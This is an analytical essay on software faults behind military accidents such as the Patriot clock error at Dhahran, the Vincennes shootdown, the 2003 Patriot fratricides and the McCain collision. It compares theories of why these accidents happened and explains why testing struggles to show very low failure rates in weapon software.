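Coupling depends most on whether people or weapons decide to fire. If people must approve each attack and have time to refuse, a theatre network is much more loosely coupled in its response to false targets, even with the same sensors and software. If weapons fire on any track in the shared picture, it is tightly coupled. Commanders may switch between these arrangements as the threat changes, and their crews may not be ready. Williams and Yampolskiy describe this danger using Scott Snook's study of how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994.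 In quiet periods, people drift away from written procedures and the system loosens. When an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, they are no longer used to it.

Loosening a nuclear plant's coupling would take years of rebuilding, but a commander could tighten a weapons network's coupling in minutes by switching off the approval step during a mass attack. A safety rating made with approval switched on would then no longer apply.

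## Software faults behind accidents with fielded weapons

A commander can change a weapon's settings in minutes, but its software may be decades old, and the crew who depend on it usually had no say in its design. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this matters more than anything that happens on the day of an accident. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that engineers or users often knew about the faults behind military accidents, or could have predicted them, but that the Pentagon's way of buying software kept anyone from fixing them in time. If he is right, many accidents that look like Perrow's normal accidents are failures of procurement. Testing this claim requires examining the cases in some detail.

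### Dhahran and the date line

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object should be at the next scan. It then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

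The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the software in effect multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer was a 1970s design that could hold only 24 bits, so it lost a little precision. The error came to about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which is harmless until there are millions of ticks:

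100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud flying at Mach 5, about 1,700 metres per second, covers some 575 metres in that time. GAO gives a somewhat larger shift, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
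| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 50 percent, too far for the system to track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its radar was looking in the wrong place.

This was a latent fault, a flaw that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. The Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft flying at up to Mach 2 in Europe, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours of operation, the error would have shifted the gate by only about 9 metres for an aircraft at that speed. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place, ran for days and faced much faster targets.

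On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries that long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. Nobody used the data to work out when the system would stop tracking, although the calculation was simple. The shift grows in direct proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours (8 hours × 50/20). On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

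Army officials blamed the late delivery of the software upgrade on wartime transport. Ding writes that the upgrade had low priority because specialists didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. He also argues that a better organizational culture in the army could not have prevented the failure. That is hard to accept, because the Israelis found the problem by attaching data recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders chose not to use their own recorders in case they caused an unexpected shutdown. Learning from small errors, as the Israelis did, is one of the habits that high-reliability researchers recommend. Telling crews that the system could fail after about 20 hours of continuous running might also have been enough to prevent the failure.

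A similar fault appeared in February 2007, when the computers on a group of F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii towards Japan failed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. A retired air force general said on American television that the pilots lost navigation, fuel information and some communications, and got home by following their tanker aircraft in clear weather. Programmers supplied a correction within days. Nobody was hurt, but pilots who had lost sight of the tankers could have been in serious trouble. The crossing was predictable and would have been easy to test in simulation.

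### The Vincennes and track 4474

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, classifies them and matches weapons to them. The crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

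Aegis's altitude data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The navy's inquiry and Congress attributed this mainly to human error. They suggested that crew members, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation.

Ding describes another explanation, which Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, reconstructed in 1992. Aegis gives each object on its radar a track number, and the airliner was 4474. A second American ship, the USS Sides, had entered the same aircraft as 4131, and the system may have automatically adopted that number. It then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, they received data on the Navy aircraft, which really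 was descending.

If this is right, the link meant to give both ships the same picture helped to mislead one of them. But the evidence doesn't rule out a simpler mistake, in which the crew read the airliner's falling range (its distance from the ship) as a falling altitude.

That mistake would have been easy to make because Aegis had no indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Controllers had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he argued for adding an indicator and ended up screaming at his boss. Jaffe concedes that his managers had some good reasons to refuse. Display space was short, more data could overload the crew, and the shape of the radar beam could make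 the calculation unreliable. But he objects to the process, in which the navy responded to RCA's written specification with one meeting of a few hours, attended by senior officers who had never operated such a system.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributing factors.

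The accident probably began with a power failure in the Tornado's IFF. Ground crew had checked the encrypted signal before the flight and found it working, but investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any challenge during the mission. The crew could follow the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

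Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded them, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit, so its crew had little information about other aircraft in the area.

When the Tornado started to descend, its path matched the software's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The description was very broad because it covered such missiles worldwide, not just the types Iraq might have. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, challenged it by IFF and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

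The three safeguards that failed in this accident (target identification, IFF and the person who approved the shot) were not really independent, though Scharre describes them that way. The software used the absence of an IFF reply as one of the features for recognizing a missile, and the Ministry of Defence concluded that a reply would have prevented the misclassification. The crew had little information besides the software's label and the missing reply. A single fault in the Tornado therefore weakened all three safeguards, which makes the accident closer to a common-mode failure than Scharre's description suggests.

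Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Coalition pilots had been nervous about the Patriots for a while because the radars kept locking on to their aircraft.

After the loss of the Tornado, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. With a battery in automatic mode, this precaution left only the command to make it ready between a false track and a launch. On 2 April, a crew gave that command, and the battery fired and shot down an F/A-18. According to Scharre, the operator either didn't know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

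Accounts differ on what the missile was aimed at. In Scharre's version, the battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its interceptor may then have found the F/A-18 by chance. This is physically plausible because, as MIT Technology Review explains, each interceptor carries its own radar and adjusts its course in flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says instead that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Ding reports a mechanism that might reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The system would then have mistaken echoes from a real aircraft for a missile that did not exist.

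Sources don't agree on how to count these events either.

| Source | Engagements in the war | Friendly-fire incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, Scharre | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Ding | 12 | 3 | 25% |

Defense Science Board (2005), the report of a Pentagon advisory panel, also counts three incidents, which together with nine engagements of Iraqi missiles make up Ding's total of 12. But in the F-16 incident the Patriot was the target and did not fire, and U.S. Army (2004), an official statement on the war, lists it separately from the two fratricides. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of how often Patriots fired at the wrong target. Both percentages leave out the very many friendly aircraft that the batteries correctly left alone.

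### Trusting the machine

The Tornado's loss is a standard example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns after a general complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked about their vigilance. Hawley described a chain of decisions that began long before the operators went on duty.

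Over 25 years the Patriot had changed from a weapon its crew operated into one they supervised. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether a crew could do it. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Later versions didn't fully correct this, and crew training never covered the problem. Instead, the Patriot force taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of fixed drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. An army board of inquiry decided that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

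Another reason, according to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), is that the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

The crews had some reason to trust the software, because ballistic missiles arrive fast and a crew that questions every label in a heavy attack will respond too late. The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation suited that kind of war, but not one with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. "Bias" also somewhat oversimplifies the actions of the crew that shot down the Tornado. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply, which seemed to confirm the danger. But the software also relied on the missing reply, so it was not an independent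 check. The crew's mistake was firing early, as the army had trained them to do.

Ding doubts that a more sceptical Patriot crew could have achieved much, since operators had so little time and information with which to overrule the software. But the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado suggests otherwise. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to support it. Progress was slow, and in 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still found that training did not prepare Patriot crews for complex engagements.

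### Steering the McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near Singapore and hit an oil tanker, the Alnic MC. Ten sailors died. No weapon was involved, but the ship's steering software confused its crew much as weapon software has confused operators in other accidents.

About an hour before the collision, the captain had switched the navigation system to its backup mode. In that mode, people at different stations around the ship could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled each propeller's thrust. The controls were on touch screens, which give less tactile feedback than a mechanical throttle. American accident investigators concluded that this design made the crew's errors more likely. They also found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued, and other inquiries found that the sailors lacked training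 on the system.

The captain had grown used to the backup mode, partly because he couldn't make sense of some automated functions during sea trials. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards, so this workaround made an accident more likely. Ding uses the case against the high-reliability school, which values experienced operators who work around a bad procedure. The argument is reasonable, though researchers in that school would hardly describe a tired and poorly trained crew as a high-reliability organization.

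Before the collision, sailors regularly disabled the system's touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and they ignored fault warnings because the display was too crowded to read. The navy had announced the contract for the system in 2008, but its human factors specialists had no part in the modernization effort. After the collision, the navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It then decided to add physical throttles.

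### Ding's explanation

Military software in the United States has typically followed a waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, testers try it, and the troops receive it. Each stage begins only when the previous one is finished, so the people who will use the software mostly see it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made during the concept stage.

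He thinks this makes accidents more likely in three ways. First, crews get confusing displays and controls. Hawley told him about an early Patriot control so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Second, developers miss flaws because they don't know how crews will use a system, as happened with the long running times at Dhahran. Third, when testers or crews do find a hazard, it is often too late to remove it.

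Ding calls this software development lifecycle theory and compares it with the two older schools.

| | Software development lifecycle | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | Contractors and senior procurement officials | Units that operate the system | Units that operate the system |
| When the important decisions happen | When officials write contracts and requirements, often a decade or more earlier | After the system enters service | During design and in service |
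| How software contributes | Its developers didn't get users' feedback | Operators lack the training to manage it | It adds complexity and tight coupling |
| What sets off the accident | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | A mistake that operators fail to contain | A new and unexpected interaction |

The 2021 evacuation of Kabul is his example of a better method. Kessel Run, an air force unit that writes its own software, had developed a flight-planning tool in short cycles, with users trying each version and asking for changes. During the 17-day airlift, which took out more than 120,000 people, planners used the tool for 2,627 flights, far more than it was designed to handle, and it began to fail intermittently. Kessel Run's programmers talked to users, tried their changes on a separate copy and fixed the problem within 12 hours. The project that Kessel Run replaced had begun in 2006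 under an ordinary contract and ten years later had still involved its users very little.

The Kabul case is weaker support than it looks. Ding points out that it was a single mission, and that a mistake in the plan might have left an aircraft without a tanker and forced it to land in a country that wouldn't take its passengers. That would have been less serious than a shootdown. He also doubts that constant updating would suit nuclear command and control. The programmers had 12 hours, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, which is too short to repair software by any method. Kabul shows that close contact with users helps people recover from a failure when the work can be delayed briefly, as Perrow would expect of a loosely coupled system.

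He chose his accident cases because other writers had already explained them by complexity or poor training, which makes them a fair challenge to the older theories. But all of them are American, ended badly, and involved software bought in the usual way. If most military software came through a waterfall process, that process can't explain why these systems had accidents and others did not. The Patriot software that misclassified two aircraft in 2003 also engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, nearly all with clear success. A stronger test would compare accident rates for similar weapons developed in different ways.

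Hindsight also makes faults look more predictable than they were. Engineers on any large project raise many objections, and Jaffe's is famous because the Vincennes later shot down an airliner. Still, some of Ding's evidence doesn't rely on later recollection. Congressional auditors had gathered their criticisms of Aegis testing before the shootdown, though they published them three weeks after it. Patriot's trouble with IFF had shown up in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

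Dhahran fits his theory less well than he suggests. The developers did hear from users, and they wrote a correction within five days, but neither the correction nor a warning the crews could act on reached them in time. Frequent updates are also disruptive in wartime. The army changed the Patriot's software six times during that conflict, and each change meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two.

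### Which accidents were normal?

Scharre presents both Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents, but Ding accepts that label mainly for the F/A-18 shootdown. Perrow counts an accident as normal when failures interact in unforeseen ways, and applying that test strictly separates the two cases fairly well.

| Case | Main failures | Known beforehand? | Normal accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Reassigned track number or misread display, under stress | Partly | Possibly |
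| Dhahran, 1991 | Rounding error that grew with time | Yes | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Silent IFF, broad missile criteria, isolated crew | Mostly | Doubtful |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track, automatic mode, change from standby | Apparently not in combination | Probably |
| F-22s, 2007 | Software error at the date line | Apparently not | No |
| McCain, 2017 | Confusing controls, backup mode, fatigue | Mostly | Doubtful |

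Dhahran was a component failure accident. A single error grew linearly until the radar lost its target, and anyone who understood the error could have predicted when this would happen. The F-22 incident was a near miss with an equally simple cause, as far as the public account shows. Nobody seems to have expected it, but Perrow's definition of a normal accident also requires separate failures to interact.

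The F/A-18 case is the best candidate for a normal accident. An automatic setting, radar interference, and a precaution introduced after another accident were each manageable alone, but they combined within moments. The operator also acted sensibly given what he or she understood, much as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

Whether the Vincennes accident fits Perrow's theory depends on which explanation is true. A misread number on a poor display is a design fault with a predictable result. The reassigned track number is much more like Perrow's examples, because it linked two ships and an unrelated aircraft over another stretch of sea. Ding objects that specialists knew the risks of changing track numbers automatically and that a simple alert would have helped. This is a good argument for the alert, but it doesn't quite settle whether anyone had foreseen a number being reassigned to an aircraft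 that happened to be landing.

The Tornado case is the hardest to classify. It had as many contributing failures as any of Perrow's cases, and the crews in the air and on the ground could not see how they fitted together, so for them it was a normal accident. But Perrow's definition excludes accidents that the designers could foresee, and operational tests had already shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The army had neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. The McCain's crew also faced a confusing system, in a crowded strait, but much of what confused them went against the navy's own design standards.

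Ding has the better explanation for most of these accidents, and Perrow for one or perhaps two. The cases are not a random sample, so the proportion means little. The two theories also overlap more than the table of verdicts suggests. Ding recognizes that procurement can be why a force has a complex, tightly coupled weapon in the first place. Consulting users earlier would probably have produced a better altitude display and throttle, but it is less likely to have revealed the ghost tracks, which came from placing several radars close together in the field.

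### The shootdowns of 2026

Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran, but the evidence doesn't yet show that automation failures caused the latest cases. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, in the early days of the war, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). At least one of the pilots soon flew again. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a surface-to-air missile hit his jet about a month later, during a mission in the campaign against Iran, and that he was rescued a second time.

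Losing three aircraft of the same type to the same ally suggests a cause beyond one person's mistake. The identification system may have been faulty, but a missing flight plan, a badly placed air corridor or a crew that had just been under attack could equally explain the losses. The Tornado inquiry found nearly all these kinds of problems in a single accident.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, US Central Command said the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). The command called this assessment preliminary and said a full investigation was under way. The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces. An American official confirmed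 anonymously to Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was still unclear whether a weapon had struck the jet. The pilot survived in good condition.

On the day of that announcement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department would stop using "friendly fire" and say "incorrect targeting" instead. The new term covers both a pilot misjudging a shape in the dark and a computer mislabeling a target. To tell these apart, investigators will have to find out what the attacking crew saw on their displays, whether the F-16's IFF was responding, and who or what chose the target.

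## Why testing misses rare interactions

Ding concedes in *Machine Failing* that even users who help design a weapon can't foresee every situation it will meet, and he equates what they miss with the unexpected interactions of normal accident theory. Testers have the same difficulty. A weapon can be in far more states than anyone could try, and even a long run of successful trials is weak evidence that failures are rare.

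### Too many states to try

Suppose 30 factors affect how an air defence battery behaves, such as its firing mode, the weather, the state of its radio link and the number of aircraft in view. If each factor can take four values, the battery has 4³⁰ possible states, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million states every second would need about 36,500 years to test them all.

Engineers can infer how a bridge will behave under loads between those they tested. If it holds 10 tonnes and 40 tonnes, it will hold 25. They can't assume this about software. The F-22's computers, for example, worked at every longitude until the aircraft reached the date line. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, explains the difference in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (2014), using an idea from the software engineer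 Fred Brooks. Nature follows universal laws, but software has "arbitrary complexity" because it has to fit whatever equipment and organizations people connect to it.

Large programs contain many errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. Even at the lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's software, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Many will be harmless, and others will matter only when several conditions coincide.

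Testers don't have to try every state if most failures depend on only a few settings. The 30 settings form 435 pairs, and each pair can take 16 combinations of values, for a total of 6,960. Each test covers 435 of these, one for each pair. Combinatorial testing therefore chooses a small set of tests that together cover every combination of values for all groups of a chosen size, such as pairs or triples.

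| Settings that must coincide | Combinations to cover | Covered by each test | Theoretical minimum of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,960 | 435 | 16 |
| 3 | 259,840 | 4,060 | 64 |
| 6 | 2.4 billion | 593,775 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

Real test plans need more tests than the minimum because their tests overlap, but a few dozen are enough to cover all pairs of conditions and a few hundred to cover all triples. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most of the failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six, which is good reason to think that testing all pairs and triples catches most faults. However, the study only covered failures that people had already noticed, and a fault that needs ten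 conditions is much less likely to get into such a sample.

Combinatorial testing covers only the settings on the testers' list. The F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 involved roughly three conditions: a false missile track, a battery in automatic mode and an order to go from standby to ready. A plan that tested every set of three conditions would have included this one only if someone had listed false tracks as a condition. The testers would also have had to try the steps in the right order, with an operator who didn't realize that switching to ready would make the battery fire.

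### What a clean record proves

If a fault occurs only when ten settings each have a particular value, and each setting has four possible values, the fault appears in one of every 1,048,576 states. Testers who pick states at random would need about a million tries, on average, to find it. Finding nothing in far fewer tries is therefore weak evidence that no such fault exists.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with that confidence takes about three million clean trials.

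The Patriot deployment of 2003 shows why such small rates matter. If each of the 60 batteries had met each of the 41,000 coalition flights once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. The table shows how many wrong shots a clean test record would still have allowed in that many encounters.

| Clean trials before the war | Failure rate still possible | Wrong shots still possible |
|---|---|---|
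| 100 | 3% | 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 750 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 7.5 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.5 |

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 1.23 million of these notional encounters. To show in advance that the rate was no higher, testers would have needed about 3.7 million encounters without a shootdown. A test range that flew 50 friendly aircraft past a battery every day would have needed about 200 years to reach that number.

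These figures are rough, because most batteries never saw most flights, but a battery may judge the same aircraft many times as it passes. Encounters also aren't independent. Testers learn much less from a hundred passes by one aircraft in the same weather than from a hundred passes by different aircraft in different conditions, so a given number of tests is even weaker evidence.

The statistical limit is also a weaker excuse for the Tornado shootdown than for the F/A-18 shootdown. According to Scharre, Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the tendency to misidentify aircraft that led to the Tornado shootdown was common enough for ordinary exercises to reveal. The F/A-18 shootdown is a more plausible example of a combination too rare for testing to find.

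A force that can't prove a lower failure rate can still reduce the number of encounters between its batteries and friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If corridors keep half the friendly flights away from the batteries, they halve the expected number of mistaken shots without further software testing.

### Proving very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers systems such as flight controls, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

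Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten testing. Engineers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the growing gaps between failures, but the last faults appear so rarely that this also takes far too long. Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program, then multiply the versions' failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that independence takes about as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

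In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By this reasoning, a weapons network that gets through a 30-day exercise without firing a wrong shot has roughly a 50 percent chance of getting through a 30-day war without firing one, even if the war is no harder than the exercise.

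Littlewood and Strigini argued that even if developers wrote highly reliable software, they could not know they had done so. They found that other evidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar programs, could help but could not make up for how far testing fell short.

Weapons are easier to test in one respect, because a limit of one wrong shot in a million encounters is far less demanding than one failure in a billion hours. A radar tracking a busy sky can accumulate encounters quickly, but making those encounters resemble war is harder.

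### Test ranges and battlefields

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot had intercepted all six of its targets on a test range. That record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent. In the war, by Rebecca Slayton's account, the Patriot missed at least 28 times out of 29. That figure comes from a disputed analysis of video footage, but if it is even roughly right, conditions in the war must have differed from those on the range, because the small number of tests can't explain the difference in results.

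Slayton describes three ways in which combat differs from testing. First, real targets behave unexpectedly. Iraq's Scuds broke up and flew in corkscrews as they came down. Testers control their targets carefully, yet nine of 80 targets launched for American missile defence tests between 2002 and 2007 failed or behaved abnormally. Second, test crews know that an attack will come within a window of several hours, whereas a crew at war may have to stay alert for weeks. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran never appeared in tests because nobody left the computer running long enough. Third, battlefields contain friendly aircraft. Planners sensibly schedule missile tests to avoid ordinary air and sea traffic, but this removes the objects that a battery might shoot at by mistake.

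Ding cites Slayton as showing that missile defence software needs vastly different settings for field tests and real use. Slayton's own argument is broader, because it applies even if nobody changes a setting. She concludes that a defence proven in one context is not proven in another, and that software can be made reliable only by using it in real operations and correcting the errors that emerge. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a rocket motor that works in New Mexico will probably work in Kuwait, and so will much of the software that steers it. Her warning applies best to functions that depend on other people's behaviour, such as identifying aircraft and exchanging tracks with allies.

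### Software that learns and changes

Machine learning makes the number of states much larger. A camera image has no short list of settings that testers could combine. Even a picture of 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible versions, more than the number of states of the battery with 30 settings. Testers can therefore only sample images and hope that the sample includes the features that affect the program's output.

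Reading the code does not help much either. Nagy and Miller (2021), who work with the US Navy, explain in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* that the navy's safety reviewers must check the code of any weapon function they rate as critical, which is impractical for functions learned from data. They count 31 possible root causes of failure in such software and at least 15 weapon functions it could affect, which gives 465 combinations to assess. If two of these problems can occur together, there are 107,880 pairs to assess.

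One proposal is to add a person to the function, for example to take over manually or abort. The function then gets a lower criticality rating and no longer needs the code check. This is reasonable if the person can recognize a wrong target. If the person approves nearly everything, as some Patriot crews did, the proposal removes a check on the software without adding an effective one.

Updates create a further problem, because clean trials of one version are only partial evidence about the next. Suppose a drone's software changes every month and testers put each version through 1,000 encounters without a failure. After five years they will have 60,000 clean trials, but if every update could affect any part of the software's behaviour, they can still rule out only failure rates above 0.3 percent for the version in use. With ordinary code, engineers can often show that a change does not affect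 most of the program, but retraining a neural network may change its response to any image.

An update can also be damaged before it reaches the weapon. Nagy and Miller describe a ship downloading new training data over a connection that keeps dropping. The values that should reveal a damaged file are misplaced, so the crew believe the download succeeded and have no way to discover that nobody has tested the weapon they now have.

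Ding has good reason to want frequent updates, since a quick correction would have saved lives at Dhahran. The Pentagon also wants to write software faster. Its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for AI-assisted development, took effect on 8 September 2026, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Faster development means known faults are fixed sooner, but it leaves less time to find new ones.

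### How far better methods help

Simulation is the obvious way to run millions of trials. If one encounter takes a second to simulate, a thousand computers can run three million in less than an hour. Simulation can also include situations that no test range could safely stage, such as a mass attack in a sky full of airliners. But a simulator that misrepresents one encounter in 1,000 can't establish that the real failure rate is below one in 1,000, however many times it runs. Engineers could easily have simulated an F-22 crossing the date line, but to simulate the Patriots' ghost tracks, they would first have had to know how radars placed close together interfere with each other.

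A force can avoid some of this by using real traffic. In shadow operation, a battery tracks and classifies actual aircraft but is not allowed to fire, and its crew record each time it would have fired. If ten batteries each classified 1,000 aircraft a day, they would reach three million encounters in 300 days. The force could then allow automatic fire in stages, starting where a mistake would do little harm.

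This is probably the best available evidence about the risk to friendly aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about missed attackers, because there are no attackers in peacetime. It provides little information about a damaged aircraft returning in an emergency without a working radio. A country losing a war will also be reluctant to wait 300 days.

In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends simulation, continuous testing and runtime assurance. Runtime assurance adds a simple monitor that takes over if the main software goes outside set limits. The monitor may be small enough to test thoroughly even if the main software isn't. It works well for rules such as "stay inside this area" or "never fire more than twice a minute". It can't detect that the main software has labelled a friendly vehicle inside the area as hostile unless it has a better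 way of telling friend from enemy.

Formal proof comes closest to solving the problem of combinations. It shows mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the proof covers, so engineers don't have to test each one. Until recently, proofs took so much work that they were practical only for small programs. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

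AI has made it much easier to prove claims about how software behaves. For example, engineers could use it to prove that no message up to a certain size can crash a drone's radio software through a memory error, provided the software runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time.

Proofs like this would remove a whole class of faults from weapon software, and armed forces have good reason to use them. But a kill web does many things at once on many machines, and some of its worst faults may depend on which message arrives first. A proof also covers only what someone has stated precisely. Engineers can define a memory error, but nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what an enemy truck looks like in camera images.

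The older accidents show how much depends on matching the method to the fault.

| Fault | What could have revealed it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock error, 1991 | One very long run, or an attempt to prove that the error stays small | Any number of short tests |
| F-22 failure at the date line, 2007 | A simulated crossing | Any number of flights elsewhere |
| Patriot's broad missile criteria, 2003 | Ordinary exercises, which did reveal misidentifications | A proof that the software applied its criteria correctly |
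| Patriot ghost tracks, 2003 | Several radars operating close together | Tests of one battery at a time |

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" testing, both during development and in operational conditions. Together with training and doctrine, these must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but the directive does not specify a failure rate. It also requires new tests after changes to a fielded weapon, including repeated software tests to check that its safety features still work.

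The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" the result. Scharre calls the new wording softer in an annotated copy published by CNAS (2023), the think tank where he works. The new wording is also more accurate, since no test programme can ensure that a complex weapon will never fail. But the directive leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Nuclear bomb designers had to meet a limit of one accidental explosion per million accidents. A comparable limit on wrong shots would at least require testers to report how many trials they had run.

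The directive also keeps the senior reviews before development and before fielding, and still allows them to be waived for urgent need. Each review requires the agreement of three officials, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The director of operational testing belongs to the working group that supports the process.

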